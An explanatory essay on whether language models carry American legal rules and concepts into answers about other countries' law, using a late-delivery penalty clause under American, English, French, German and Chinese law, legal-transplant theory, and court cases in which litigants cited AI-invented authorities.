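# Do Language Models Carry American Law and Values into Other Legal Systems?

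## Legal traditions, training data and four kinds of error

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write answers in ordinary language by training on a huge amount of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people in many countries now ask them about dismissal, rent, inheritance and contracts. The right answer depends on where the question arises. Much of the models' training text is in English, and much of the legal text is American, so lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether the models bring American rules, legal concepts and priorities into answers about other countries' law. A wrong answer about German law does not prove that this has happened, because the model may have learned too little German law.

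### Jurisdictions and traditions

A jurisdiction is a country, state or other territory with its own law. Germany is one, and so is California, because American contract law is mostly state law. A legal tradition is a family of legal systems that share sources and methods, though their rules can still differ. In 2012 the High Court of Australia extended its law on contractual penalties to payments that do not depend on a breach. Three years later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption refused to extend English law in the same way, although they accepted that Australian decisions carry "strong persuasive force" in their court.

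The common law is the tradition of England and most of its former colonies, including the United States. Both statutes and court decisions are binding, and lower courts must follow the rulings of higher courts. Lawyers argue by showing that their case resembles one earlier decision and differs from another. *Cavendish* is a typical example. To decide when a contract may set the sum owed for breaching it, the two judges went back through a line of decisions to the sealed bonds of the sixteenth century. They called the resulting rule an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice" but kept it, although they doubted that modern courts would have invented it.

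Civil law is the tradition of continental Europe, Latin America and much of East Asia, and its main source of law is the code. A German lawyer starts from a numbered provision, breaks it into its conditions and asks whether the facts meet each of them. Earlier judgments matter a good deal in practice, but as interpretations of the code. The amount of case law in a country does not show which tradition it belongs to. In *MultiLegalPile*, a collection of legal text for training models, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) found that judgments often outnumber legislation even in civil-law countries, and gave Switzerland as an example.

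Legal traditions can differ in their results as well as their methods. In *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?*, Engel (2024) uses the textbook example of remedies for breach of contract. A civil-law court will by default order the party in breach to perform, and a bailiff can enforce the order. In common-law countries, the other party can normally sue only for money.

Islamic law rests on the Quran and the Sunna, the recorded practice of the Prophet Muhammad. Jurists extended these texts by consensus and analogy, and their conclusions belong to schools of law. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and the main Shia school is the Ja'fari. Someone arguing a point of Islamic law looks for the text and then for the established opinion of the relevant school, so the same question can have different correct answers in different schools. Most states that apply Islamic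 law today have put parts of it into statutes, especially on family and inheritance, and keep these alongside codes or case law of European origin.

Comparative lawyers group legal systems in several ways. The French scholar René David put common law and civil law in a single Western family because he thought they differed in technique but hardly at all in ideology. If David was right, an American rule that wrongly appears in an answer about Italian law is less foreign to that system than one that appears in an answer about Islamic inheritance.

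### What the models learn from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into small pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Phrases that are common in the text therefore become likely in the output. If most passages about penalty clauses call them unenforceable, the model's answers will tend to do the same, unless nearby text, such as the name of a German statute, makes a different answer more likely. The second stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to follow requests and behave as an assistant. It may also change which country's law the model uses by default.

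English dominates the text available for training language models. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 49.5 per cent of websites were in English in mid-August 2026, against 6.0 per cent in Spanish and 5.9 per cent in German, and the English share had barely changed in a year. Websites are only a proxy for training text. The archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web, is a closer one, because two widely used training collections, Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb, derive from it. In December 2024 Common Crawl started a project to correct the overrepresentation of English. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, Niklaus and colleagues counted 10.4 terabytes of English out of 27, or roughly 39 per cent.

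The American share of this text is harder to establish. An address that ends in .de or .br points to a country, but Common Crawl cannot map .com or .net to any region. In one 2025 crawl, 55.4 per cent of addresses had generic endings like these and 42.4 per cent had country endings. English text also includes Indian judgments, Nigerian newspapers and the English versions of European Union law.

For legal text the picture is sharper, because Niklaus and colleagues assembled their corpus by source. Only about one page in a thousand in mC4 contains legal material, so they filtered that material out and added other collections to it. The result holds 689 gigabytes in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions:

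| Part of MultiLegalPile | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law (English, mainly from the United States) | 292 GB | 42% |
| European Union legal documents | 179 GB | 26% |
| Text gathered from national and other legal sources | 112 GB | 16% |
| Legal pages filtered from mC4 | 106 GB | 15% |

The Pile of Law is an earlier collection of court opinions, contracts, legislative records and administrative rules. *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024), a survey, gives its original size as 256 gigabytes. With the Pile of Law included, English accounts for more than half the words in MultiLegalPile, and American English for about half the tokens. To correct for this imbalance, Niklaus and colleagues drew on the smaller languages more often than their size warranted when training their own models. MultiLegalPile's 24 languages are all from the European Union, so it has no Arabic,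 Chinese or Japanese.

These numbers give a reason to suspect borrowing but don't establish it. MultiLegalPile dates from 2023 and was used for small models that classify documents, which are very different from today's chatbots. Companies seldom disclose what their commercial models were trained on, and Engel counts this among the main limits on interpreting any result. Proportions can also mislead, because a model could reproduce a provision of the German Civil Code word for word even if German law were a tiny fraction of its training text. Such a provision is only a few lines long, and many German websites repeat it.

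### One late delivery under five laws

Suppose a company agrees to deliver a machine by 1 March and promises to pay the buyer 100,000 if the machine is late. The buyer is also a company, both sides had lawyers, and they negotiated the clause. The machine arrives late, and the buyer can prove a loss of 20,000, which is about what both sides would have expected when they signed.

| Law | What happens to the clause | What the buyer gets |
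|---|---|---|
| American | Falls if the sum is unreasonably large | Probably 20,000, as ordinary damages |
| English | Falls only if out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | 100,000 or 20,000, nothing in between |
| French | Stands, but the judge may change the figure | 100,000, or less if the judge finds it manifestly excessive |
| German | Stands, because a merchant made the promise | 100,000, apart from a disputed exception |
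| Chinese | Stands, but a court may reduce it on request | Probably much less than 100,000 |

American lawyers often start from a restatement, a summary of case law that courts are free to adopt. Section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* lets the parties set damages in advance if the amount is reasonable in light of "the anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is "unenforceable on grounds of public policy as a penalty", though people often describe such a clause as void. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted this wording and explained that it harmonises the restatement with the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that nearly every American state has enacted for sales of goods. A sum five times the loss is hard to justify by either measure, so the clause is probably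 unenforceable and the buyer recovers 20,000. Because the test refers to anticipated or actual loss, a sum that looked reasonable at signing can be enforceable even if the actual loss is small.

English courts long asked a similar question, whether the sum was a genuine pre-estimate of the loss. Since *Cavendish*, a clause fails if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party in having the contract performed, and that interest can go beyond compensation. The court judges the clause as of the date of the contract, so the later figure of 20,000 is not decisive. If the parties were well advised and of comparable strength, the court also starts from a strong presumption that they knew what was legitimate. But the UK Supreme Court expected that in a simple damages clause the interest would rarely extend beyond compensation. An English lawyer could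 argue the machine case either way. If the clause is a penalty, the judge cannot reduce the sum. The clause is wholly unenforceable, and the buyer can claim only ordinary damages.

In France the agreed sum is the starting point. In a translation commissioned by the French Ministry of Justice, Article 1231-5 of the Civil Code provides that the court may award "neither a higher nor a lower sum". But the court may change a figure that is "manifestly excessive or derisory", even if neither side asks, and the parties cannot contract out of that power. The article contains no formula, so the reduced award need not be 20,000. According to notes on the website of the University of Texas School of Law, the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, denied judges this power from 1866 until statutes of 1975 and 1985 granted it. The article also prevents the buyer from recovering the penalty without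 first giving the seller notice to perform, unless the failure to perform is permanent.

Under section 343 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a court may reduce a disproportionately high penalty to an appropriate amount if the debtor applies for this and has not yet paid. The court must consider every legitimate interest of the creditor, including non-financial ones. Section 348 of the Commercial Code (HGB), reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 348 HGB*, denies this relief to any merchant who promised the penalty in the course of business. A University of Mannheim student handout prints the two provisions side by side. Here the seller, a company, made the promise, so the full 100,000 is due.

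In 2008 the German Federal Court of Justice, in a dispute over children's heat cushions, derived a power to reduce a merchant's penalty from the general duty of good faith in section 242 BGB. Rieble (2009), in *"Kinderwärmekissen" und Vertragsstrafendogmatik*, attacked the judgment for departing from the statute, a natural complaint in a tradition where the code is supposed to be the final authority. According to the English text in LawEuro's *Title 4. Earnest, contractual penalty*, a German buyer may also claim a penalty for lateness on top of the delivery itself, but loses the penalty by accepting the late machine without reserving the right to it.

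Article 585 of the Chinese Civil Code ties the agreed sum more closely to the loss. At a party's request, a court or arbitral tribunal may raise a sum that is lower than the loss or reduce one that is excessively higher. The Supreme People's Court's 2023 interpretation of the Code's contract provisions adds a guideline that a sum more than 30 per cent above the loss will generally count as excessive. For a loss of 20,000, the threshold is 26,000. A court will usually be ready to reduce a sum above the threshold, but the threshold does not determine the amount awarded. A party that broke the contract in bad faith will generally get no reduction.

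Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption remarked that almost every major Western legal system has some rule against excessive penalties. Some of this similarity comes from a common source in Roman law, and some from legal transplants, which are rules that one system has taken from another. The similarity makes it hard to find fault with vague answers. For example, "Courts may refuse to enforce an excessive penalty" sounds acceptable for all five countries but would badly mislead the German seller.

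### Four ways to get the German answer wrong

Suppose the buyer is a company in Munich that types its question in English, and the chatbot replies with the law of New York. The answer may describe New York law flawlessly, but it makes a jurisdiction error because it applies the law of a place the user did not mean. Wang and Suresh (2026) study errors of this type in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* They ask questions that name no country and record the country that each answer names or implies. For example, they classify an answer as American if it mentions the IRS, the American tax authority, and as British if it mentions HMRC, the British equivalent.

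A reply that begins "Under German law" and then declares the clause unenforceable, leaving the buyer with 20,000, is a rule import, because it names the right jurisdiction but applies another system's rule. This is worse for the user than a jurisdiction error, because the answer mentions no American agency or statute that might make the user suspicious. A second-hand account may not show which of the two errors occurred. Wang and Suresh cite a press report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to their clients. That advice was a jurisdiction error if it presented the rules as American and a rule import if it presented them as Canadian.

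Suppose instead that the chatbot tells the Munich company that the 100,000 stands because German courts ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss, and experienced companies can usually judge this for themselves. The chatbot reaches the right figure through foreign reasoning. This is a framing import, an answer that analyses the right jurisdiction's law through another system's concepts or tests. The error does no harm until the facts change. If a private individual had promised the penalty, section 343 would apply and a German court would reduce the sum, but the borrowed test would point towards striking out the whole clause. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with agreed answers) will miss the error if it scores only the final result.

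The telling sign of a framing import is the use of a foreign test to reach the conclusion. Foreign vocabulary is weak evidence, at least when the answer is in English, because anyone who explains French contract law in English has to compromise on terms. Translators working for the French Ministry of Justice rendered *se porter fort* as "to stand surety" and admitted in a footnote that the common law has no exact equivalent.

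Value import, in which an answer ranks rights or interests as another legal system does, can appear where local law leaves room for judgment. Under Article 1231-5, a French judge looks for a manifest excess and has discretion over the rest. An answer that cuts the penalty to exactly 20,000 because the buyer deserves only compensation gives compensation the priority it has in American contract law. French law allows the reduced sum to stay above the loss, as a sanction. An answer that praises the seller's freedom to deliver late and pay for the damage echoes the American literature on "efficient breach", the idea that breaking a contract can be economically better than performing it. That answer fits poorly with a German provision that also protects the creditor's non-financial interests. Constitutional rights cases leave more room for this error than penalty clauses do, since courts have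 to rank free speech against dignity or public order. Answers about these rights are also harder to score, because competent lawyers within one country disagree about the ranking.

### Borrowing or ignorance

A knowledge gap is a wrong answer that results from missing information about the local law and matches no other system in particular. For example, the chatbot might tell the Munich company that German judges must halve any penalty above twice the loss, a rule that none of the five systems contains.

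Relying on out-of-date law is also an error of this kind, and an experiment by Engel shows how it can be mistaken for a difference in social attitudes. A caterer has agreed to supply 200 wedding menus with guinea fowl at 90 euros each, but wants 120 euros after bird flu drives up the cost of poultry. Engel asked GPT-3.5 to predict whether a court would adjust the contract, and collected 100 answers in each of four languages. More than two thirds of the German answers predicted an adjustment, compared with about half in English, a little over a third in French and almost none in Italian. The French figure might reflect French law before a 2016 reform introduced a provision on unforeseen changes of circumstances. It might equally reflect social attitudes, since survey measures of social trust rank the four countries in much the same order. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and its percentages are of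 historical interest only, but researchers still cannot tell from a difference between answers alone what caused it.

One way to separate borrowing from ignorance is to check whether a model's wrong answers match the American answer more often than expected by chance. In a multiple-choice test on German law, each question could have one correct option and three wrong ones, including the answer under American law. A model that guesses evenly would choose the American option in a third of its errors on average, or 10 times in 30 errors. Fourteen would look suspicious, but a guessing model would produce 14 or more about 9 per cent of the time. With 300 errors, 140 American answers would be the same proportion, but a guessing model would produce that many or more only about once in a million trials.

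The main difficulty is choosing the baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. The American rule may attract errors because it is intuitive, in which case people with no legal training would pick it too, and their answers would make a better baseline than an even split among the wrong options. Another remedy is to include the answer from a third system, such as French law, among the options. If the model wrongly picks French law as often as American law, it may be confusing legal systems in general, and its training on American text explains little. The test also needs many different questions, since a hundred answers to one question all reflect the same quirk.

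A test for imported American law also needs questions on which the legal systems give different answers. Where German and American law agree, an answer borrowed from American law is still marked correct. An answer that calls a contractual penalty unenforceable in Germany could have come from either American or English law, because the two overlap so much. An answer that judges an English clause solely by whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss might be a rule import from the United States, or it might be English law from before 2015. Only a question on which American law and the older English law differ could distinguish the two.

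If a model doesn't know section 348 HGB, a developer can supply the text through retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant passages before it answers. A model with an American habit may quote the same passage correctly and still ask whether the 100,000 was a reasonable estimate of the loss. The two problems can also occur together, because a model is probably most likely to fall back on American law where it knows little German law. Counting matches will show that the model fell back on American law, but finding out whether better knowledge of German law would have prevented this requires supplying that law and running the questions again.

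## What happens when legal rules move between countries

Countries have copied each other's laws for centuries, and scholars disagree about how much of a rule stays the same in its new country. In a history of the debate, Graziadei dates its start to the early 1970s, when a congress of comparative lawyers discussed the reception of foreign law and the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson made it a major subject.

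### Why lawyers copy

Watson (1974) argued in *Legal Transplants* that most legal change comes from borrowing, and that a society's law does not normally grow out of its own life. Legrand repeats one of Watson's examples in *A impossibilidade de "transplantes jurídicos"*, the Portuguese version of a 1997 article attacking the book. A set of rules on the property of married couples passed from the Visigoths into the law of the Iberian Peninsula, then from Spain to California, and from there to other western American states. These societies had little in common, and Watson concluded that moving a rule is socially easy. He also thought that lawyers could draft one basic code of private law for the whole Western world without great difficulty.

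Watson attributed this to the habits of the legal profession. Lawyers and judges have to justify their solutions by citing some authority, and a rule from a respected foreign system has authority that an invented rule lacks. He gave little weight to differences in legal mentality. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had described how English and Scottish teams, trying to unify their contract law, approached what they had assumed was common ground with opposite habits of thought. Watson called this account too academic. He wrote that practising lawyers and business people in the two countries notice only the differences between the rules, often with irritation.

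The history is good evidence that rules move between countries, but weaker evidence about their effects after they arrive. Watson thought that comparative lawyers should study the similarity of rules and leave aside how they operate in society. His account also fits some fields better than others. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, reports that the legal scholar William Ewald compared it with American law during the Revolution and found it roughly right about private law but wrong about public law, because political events had changed the rules there.

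### Kidneys and carburettors

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Otto Kahn-Freund (1974), a former professor of comparative law at Oxford, warned legislators that some rules are much harder to transfer between countries than others. He imagined a scale with a carburettor at one end and a kidney at the other. A carburettor will work in a second car if the mechanic fits it properly, but a transplanted kidney may fail because the new body rejects it. Most legal rules belong somewhere between the two.

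Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that one nation's laws would suit another only by a great coincidence, because laws depend on climate, religion, trade, customs and government. Kahn-Freund thought that industrial life had weakened most of these obstacles to borrowing laws and that politics had become the main one. He thought legislators should ask how far a foreign rule depends on how its home country distributes power, including whether the government answers to parliament and what unions, employers, churches and lawyers can block.

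Family law had moved between countries surprisingly quickly. The idea that divorce should offer a way out of a failed marriage, rather than punish a guilty spouse, had spread through much of the developed world, and England had taken even details of its new divorce law from Australia and New Zealand. Ireland kept its constitutional ban on divorce, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Court procedure hardly moved. Nineteenth-century liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany, where the legal profession hated it. In 1924, with almost no opposition, Germany replaced it with a bench on which judges and lay members sit together.

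Kahn-Freund's main target was the Industrial Relations Act 1971, in which the British Parliament had copied a good deal of American labour law. An American collective agreement was usually a formal written contract for one plant, so it made sense to enforce it as a contract. A British one was often a resolution passed by a permanent committee during continuous bargaining, and much of it rested on unwritten custom. The Act also let a court decide which union an employer had to recognise, a decision made in the United States by a regulatory commission. Kahn-Freund regarded this as a policy choice for which a British minister should answer in Parliament.

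Kahn-Freund expected the Act's rules on unfair dismissal to settle more easily, because they protected individual workers without changing the balance between unions and employers. The rules came from German law by way of an international labour recommendation, and Parliament had already weakened them. A worker who won could claim compensation but could not insist on getting the job back, because English judges traditionally refused to enforce employment contracts. In 1974 Parliament repealed the Act but kept the protection against unfair dismissal. This fits his theory, though the unions might have fought a statute without foreign origins just as hard.

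Kahn-Freund's scale is easier to apply after a country has accepted or rejected a foreign rule than before. The law on bills of exchange is among the most technical areas of law, yet Britain refused to join the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on the subject. British lawyers were proud of their own statute of 1882 and would not accept that a forged signature could ever pass good title. Kahn-Freund counted the legal profession's influence as a form of political power, which lets his theory account for this case but makes it harder to refute.

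### When only the words arrive

Britain also took the phrase "national origin" from the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 for its own law on racial discrimination. Kahn-Freund remarked that the phrase might mean something very different in a country with a long tradition of immigration. He saw such a difference in meaning as an exception, but Legrand thinks it arises every time a rule moves between countries.

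Legrand argues that a rule consists of words and their meaning. The words never fix the meaning completely, so readers have to supply part of it, and they learn how to do this from their upbringing and legal education. He even says that an English child is a common lawyer in the making long before considering law school. When another country adopts the words of a rule, people with different training read them and give them a different meaning. Legrand concludes that the result is a different rule and that a true legal transplant is impossible. He accepts that words and ideas migrate but denies that they stay the same.

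Watson replied that he had never claimed that rules stay the same when they move between countries. He had argued for decades that a rule becomes something different in its new home, and that the borrowing still matters because it explains where the rule came from. He also used one of Legrand's examples against him. Legrand had said that the German word *Brot* means something different from the French word *pain*, although both translate as "bread". Watson agreed, but added that *pain* also means something different to a poor village housewife than to a wealthy Parisian businessman. If meaning varies so much within France, it is hard to see why a rule should lose its identity at the national border in particular. Teubner also objects that Western countries have often taken over each other's institutions quickly and smoothly, which is difficult to explain under Legrand's theory.

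Much of this quarrel is about what counts as the same rule. If meaning is part of a rule, and meaning always shifts a little, Legrand is right by definition. It is more useful to ask whether the shift is large enough to change the outcome of cases. *Law, Language and Knowledge*, a later work on the cultural side of the debate, argues that a borrowed concept works the same way in both countries only if they share the frame of meaning around it.

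*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares judicial guidelines, case law and policy documents on artificial intelligence in courts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China. The same terms appear in all four countries, but their meanings in the common-law countries differ from those in China. In common-law courts, "transparency" means that the parties can see enough to challenge how a system was used, while in China it means that supervising authorities can see what the courts are doing. Common-law courts consider a system "reliable" if it gets the individual case right, which the opposing side can contest and the judge can enforce with sanctions afterwards. Chinese courts look for reliability across the whole system and secure it through central oversight. Common-law lawyers treat bias as a threat to the rights of the person before the court, while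 Chinese policy treats it as a danger to social harmony and a technical flaw.

Lim and Akdemir consider the objection that their comparison mixes two differences, because China differs from the common-law countries in both political regime and legal tradition. They answer that the illusion of agreement is most serious where the premises are furthest apart, and that continental European courts share too many constitutional commitments with common-law courts for a comparison between them to reveal it. This is a fair reason for choosing China, but it doesn't establish which difference explains their findings. Kahn-Freund's political explanation fits those findings at least as well as Legrand's cultural one.

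### Good faith in Britain

Teubner called a foreign rule an "irritant" rather than a transplant that either succeeds or fails, because it triggers changes in the surrounding law and in the part of society which that law regulates, and is itself changed in the process. His example is a 1993 European directive, which Britain implemented through regulations in 1994. Under the directive, a term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's disadvantage. English law had no general duty of good faith between contracting parties, and in *Walford v Miles* (1992) the House of Lords had rejected a duty to negotiate in good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

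In Germany, the duty of good faith in section 242 BGB had become one of the most important rules in private law. Courts used it to add duties that the contract did not mention, to stop people from abusing their rights, and to rewrite contracts when circumstances changed drastically. Professors then arranged the decisions into an elaborate system. Teubner guessed that English judges would never work this way. He expected them to develop good faith case by case for familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, using broad principles as loose arguments.

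He expected a second change to come from the economy. German companies tended to have long-term relations with their banks, suppliers and employees, and duties of cooperation helped those relations to work. British companies competed harder and planned over shorter periods, so a duty to cooperate would have few such relations to support. He thought British courts were more likely to use good faith to restrain powerful companies. A directive meant to bring the two laws together would then create new differences between them.

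Teubner was writing only a few years after the directive took effect, so this was mostly a forecast. His economic explanation also does not fully account for the United States, which he groups with Britain as a liberal market economy, even though the Uniform Commercial Code and the American restatement both require good faith in the performance of contracts. The type of economy may influence how courts use the duty, but it cannot by itself determine whether a country has one.

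Similar legal phrases can also differ in meaning. *The concept of good faith*, a study of the idea across European systems, observes that English lawyers often speak of "acting in bad faith" where continental lawyers would say "acting contrary to good faith". The English phrase suggests dishonesty, while the continental phrase refers to a standard that even an honest person can fail to meet.

### Plea bargaining outside the United States

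American law has been very influential since the Second World War. Langer (2004), in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Translations*, calls it arguably the most influential legal system in the world and says it has influenced fields including constitutional, tax, securities, corporate and patent law. He asks whether plea bargaining has also Americanised criminal procedure elsewhere. In an American plea bargain, the prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence and the defendant pleads guilty. The plea ends the dispute between the two sides, so there is no trial. In the civil-law tradition, a criminal case is an official inquiry into the truth, so a confession is one piece of evidence and the judge remains responsible for the result.

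Langer compared four civil-law countries that had introduced some form of negotiated or consensual justice:

| Country | Who makes the deal | Main difference from the American practice |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defence counsel and the trial judge | The defendant confesses, and the court must still establish the facts |
| Italy | Defence and prosecutor | They ask the judge for a sentence reduced by up to a third, without a guilty plea |
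| Argentina | Defence and prosecutor | The judge decides on the written file of the investigation and can still acquit |
| France | Prosecutor and suspect, for lesser offences | The prosecutor proposes a measure such as a fine, with little room to bargain |

Langer calls this process translation because each country had to express a foreign idea in the terms of its own procedure. Each made different choices, so the civil-law systems of Europe and Latin America diverged from one another more than they became Americanised.

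Germany also shows why a resemblance is poor proof of borrowing. Langbein (1979), in *Land Without Plea Bargaining*, argued that West Germany had deliberately designed its procedure to do without bargaining in cases of serious crime. Bargaining over confessions developed there in the following decades. *The Turn to Confession Bargaining in German Criminal Procedure* finds that it resembles American plea bargaining in many respects, but that the central negotiation is with the judge. Overloaded courts might have arrived at something similar without an American example.

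### A test across 49 countries

These case studies don't show how often imported law works badly. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, looked for a general pattern in data from 49 countries. They measured "legality", meaning how well legal institutions work in practice, using five indicators: the effectiveness of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that a government will seize property, and the risk that it will repudiate its contracts. They separated countries that had developed their own law from those that had received it from abroad. For the receiving countries, they considered whether lawmakers had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or whether the population already knew its basic principles.

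How a country received its law predicted how well its legal institutions worked better than the law's legal family, such as French or English, did. Countries that took foreign law they had neither adapted nor been familiar with had weaker institutions and, through them, lower incomes.

The finding supports Kahn-Freund and Langer more than Watson, since how a country adapts a rule after receiving it seems to matter. But 49 countries are a small sample, and the researchers had to judge for themselves which countries had been receptive. Capable officials may also explain both the careful adaptation of foreign law and the good courts. The study measures whether institutions function, so it cannot settle Legrand's question about meaning.

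Treatises and other legal materials still circulate mainly within legal families, partly because the people who write them trained in the countries where those families began. Spamann cautions against treating this circulation as proof of influence, because it need not change the substance of the law in the countries that receive the materials, where a court can cite English books for a century and still reach its own results.

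### Comparing answers to the same problem

The usual method for judging whether two countries have the same law is functionalism, which starts from a practical problem and compares how each system solves it. Its best-known textbook is Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz's *An Introduction to Comparative Law*. Suppose a company has promised that, if it delivers a machine late, it will pay the buyer far more than the delay costs. A functionalist would ask how English law treats that promise, rather than whether English law has a *clause pénale*. This avoids being misled by false friends, words that look alike but differ in meaning. Kahn-Freund warned elsewhere that the French *contrat* and *domicile* do not mean the same as the English "contract" and "domicile".

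The method assumes that different societies face the same problems and often reach similar results by different legal routes. Critics doubt both assumptions. Teubner argues that globalisation has produced different economies with different problems for the law to solve. Frankenberg, in *Critical Comparisons* (1985), and other critics object that researchers cannot set aside their own legal education when they describe the problem. With penalty clauses, a single word can introduce this bias. Asking what courts do about an "excessive" sum suggests measuring the sum against the loss. That comparison is more natural in American law than in German law, where a penalty may be meant to make the debtor perform.

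Functionalism is still hard to do without because a comparison has to hold something constant. Benchmarks that give a model the same facts under several countries' laws rely on this approach. They work well for finding rule imports, which change the outcome, but less well for finding framing imports, which may not change it.

### Borrowing without a legislature

If Watson is right that a rule can easily be taken out of its original setting, we would expect a model to import foreign rules in any field where foreign text is plentiful. Lawyers borrow rules by copying the authorities they can find, and a model would do so in a similar way, because it tends to repeat the phrases most common in its training text.

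Kahn-Freund's theory is more useful for predicting where an imported rule would do damage than how often rules would be imported. An American rule on the sale of goods might be close enough to the local one to cause little trouble, but an American account of union recognition or of a prosecutor's powers would assume institutions that the other country lacks. The worst errors would therefore probably be in procedure, collective labour law and constitutional law, even if a model borrowed American rules equally often in every area of law.

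If Legrand is right, most imports should be framing imports. An answer would cite the correct German section but read it as an American lawyer would, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem. His theory fits the way models learn in one respect. Lim and Akdemir use a study of speeches in the American Congress to show how a word takes its meaning from the words around it. When speaking about abortion, Republicans tended to use words about babies and children, and Democrats words about women's choice. Models learn from such patterns. If "transparency" occurs mostly near discussions of American lawyers challenging evidence, an answer in English about Chinese courts may start from the same associations.

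Teubner's and Langer's work suggests looking for answers that mix legal systems. A model that wrongly gave English contracts a general duty of good faith might also invent matching duties of disclosure and renegotiation. An answer about plea bargaining in Germany might correctly include the defendant's confession but wrongly add that the prosecutor will drop some charges in return for a guilty plea. Scoring such an answer simply as right or wrong would lose its most informative part. An answer that Germany has no plea bargaining at all would point to a different fault, outdated information, because Langbein wrote roughly that in 1979 and the law has since changed.

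None of these scholars was writing about language models, and the comparison has limits. The British Parliament knew that it was using American labour law in 1971, and it chose which parts to take. When a model applies the New York rule on penalties to a contract in Munich, nobody has decided that it should. Asking who holds power, as Kahn-Freund did, can explain why a legislature borrows, but a model's borrowing has to be explained by its training text and what developers did afterwards.

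Legrand argues that when a legal rule is transplanted, local readers give its foreign words a local meaning. A framing import can do the reverse, because a language model can copy a provision faithfully from the German code and still give it a foreign meaning. Legrand's view that readers supply much of a rule's meaning still applies, with the model as the reader.

After a country adopts a foreign rule, judges interpret it, lawyers find its weak points, and parliament can amend or repeal it. German courts spent a century turning good faith into a usable body of law. No court does this for a foreign rule that a chatbot brings into an answer. If a judge or an opposing lawyer notices the mistake, it is corrected only in that case. The model stays the same, and the next user may get the same answer or a different one.

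The standard of success also differs. Once a parliament enacts a foreign rule, that rule is local law, even if it works badly, and lawyers are right to apply it. An answer is therefore not necessarily wrong because it states a rule of foreign origin. In 1972 an answer that described British labour law in largely American terms could have been correct, and the same may be true today in many countries in fields such as securities law, where American influence has been strong. A researcher counting rule imports therefore has to check first whether the country itself has borrowed the rule. If it has not, the answer is wrong, even if the American rule might suit local business well.

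## American law in answers for other English-speaking countries

Britain, Ireland, Canada and Australia share a language and, for the most part, a common-law tradition with the United States. This makes them a fairly clean test of whether language models carry American law into other legal systems. If a chatbot gives a tenant in Sydney the law of California, neither translation nor an unfamiliar type of legal source can explain the mistake. The mistake is also harder to notice in these countries, because a Californian rule in ordinary legal English does not look out of place in a London court filing.

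### American traces in court filings

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that chatbots' "view" of the law is "often based heavily on US and historic law". Its list of signs that a party may have used AI includes American spelling, overseas cases and unfamiliar citations, sometimes from the United States. The first version of the guidance, issued in December 2023, gave much the same warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Judges In England And Wales Are Issued Official Guidance On AI*. The 2025 text contains no figures, so it is evidence of what senior judges believe rather than a measurement. It also mentions "historic" law, and out-of-date English law can look American, as it does with penalty clauses.

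An early example of American spelling is in *Harber v HMRC* (2023), in which a taxpayer appealing against a penalty gave a UK tax tribunal model-generated summaries of nine of its own earlier decisions, none of which existed. The spelling is some evidence of what text the model learned from, but little evidence that it applied American law, because the decisions were supposed to be British ones about British tax penalties.

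A foreign legal term is somewhat better evidence. *AI In Litigation* (Hayes, 2025), written for the Irish law firm William Fry, describes *Reddan -v- An Bord Pleanála* (2025), an Irish High Court case in which a man without a lawyer wanted to challenge the planning permission for a golf club. He had called an architect's statement "subordination to perjury", apparently meaning subornation of perjury, which is getting another person to lie under oath. Judge Nolan did not recognise the phrase as Irish law and thought it probably came from Scotland or the United States. The man said he had found it while researching online, and the judge thought it had "all the hallmarks of Chat GPT, or some similar AI tool".

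If the judge was right about the chatbot and the phrase was American, the chatbot brought a small piece of American framing into the case. Neither point is certain. The man could have found the phrase on an American website without using AI, and it could just as well have come from a Scottish source.

In several other cases, the false authority looked local. The law firm CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* describes a 2025 English High Court case in which one side relied on a supposed 2018 Court of Appeal decision against an NHS hospital trust. The parties named in that decision had been in a county court in 2016, but the appeal never happened. The judge found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, could produce the same false reference.

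*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, describes a case in which Judge Dann of the Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal asked ChatGPT about a nonexistent Queensland appeal decision that a litigant had cited. ChatGPT replied with an account of a solicitor's suspension, his request to postpone it, and the harm to his clients. Matheson's *Judicial guidance on AI use in litigation* reports that one party's submissions in a 2025 Irish case contained a quotation attributed to the Court of Justice of the European Union that could not be found.

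These models seem to have learned what a local citation looks like without learning which cases exist, which is a knowledge gap. If they had fallen back on American law, they would have supplied American cases. An invented English case could still contain an American rule, but a judge who finds that the case is fictitious has no reason to look for one.

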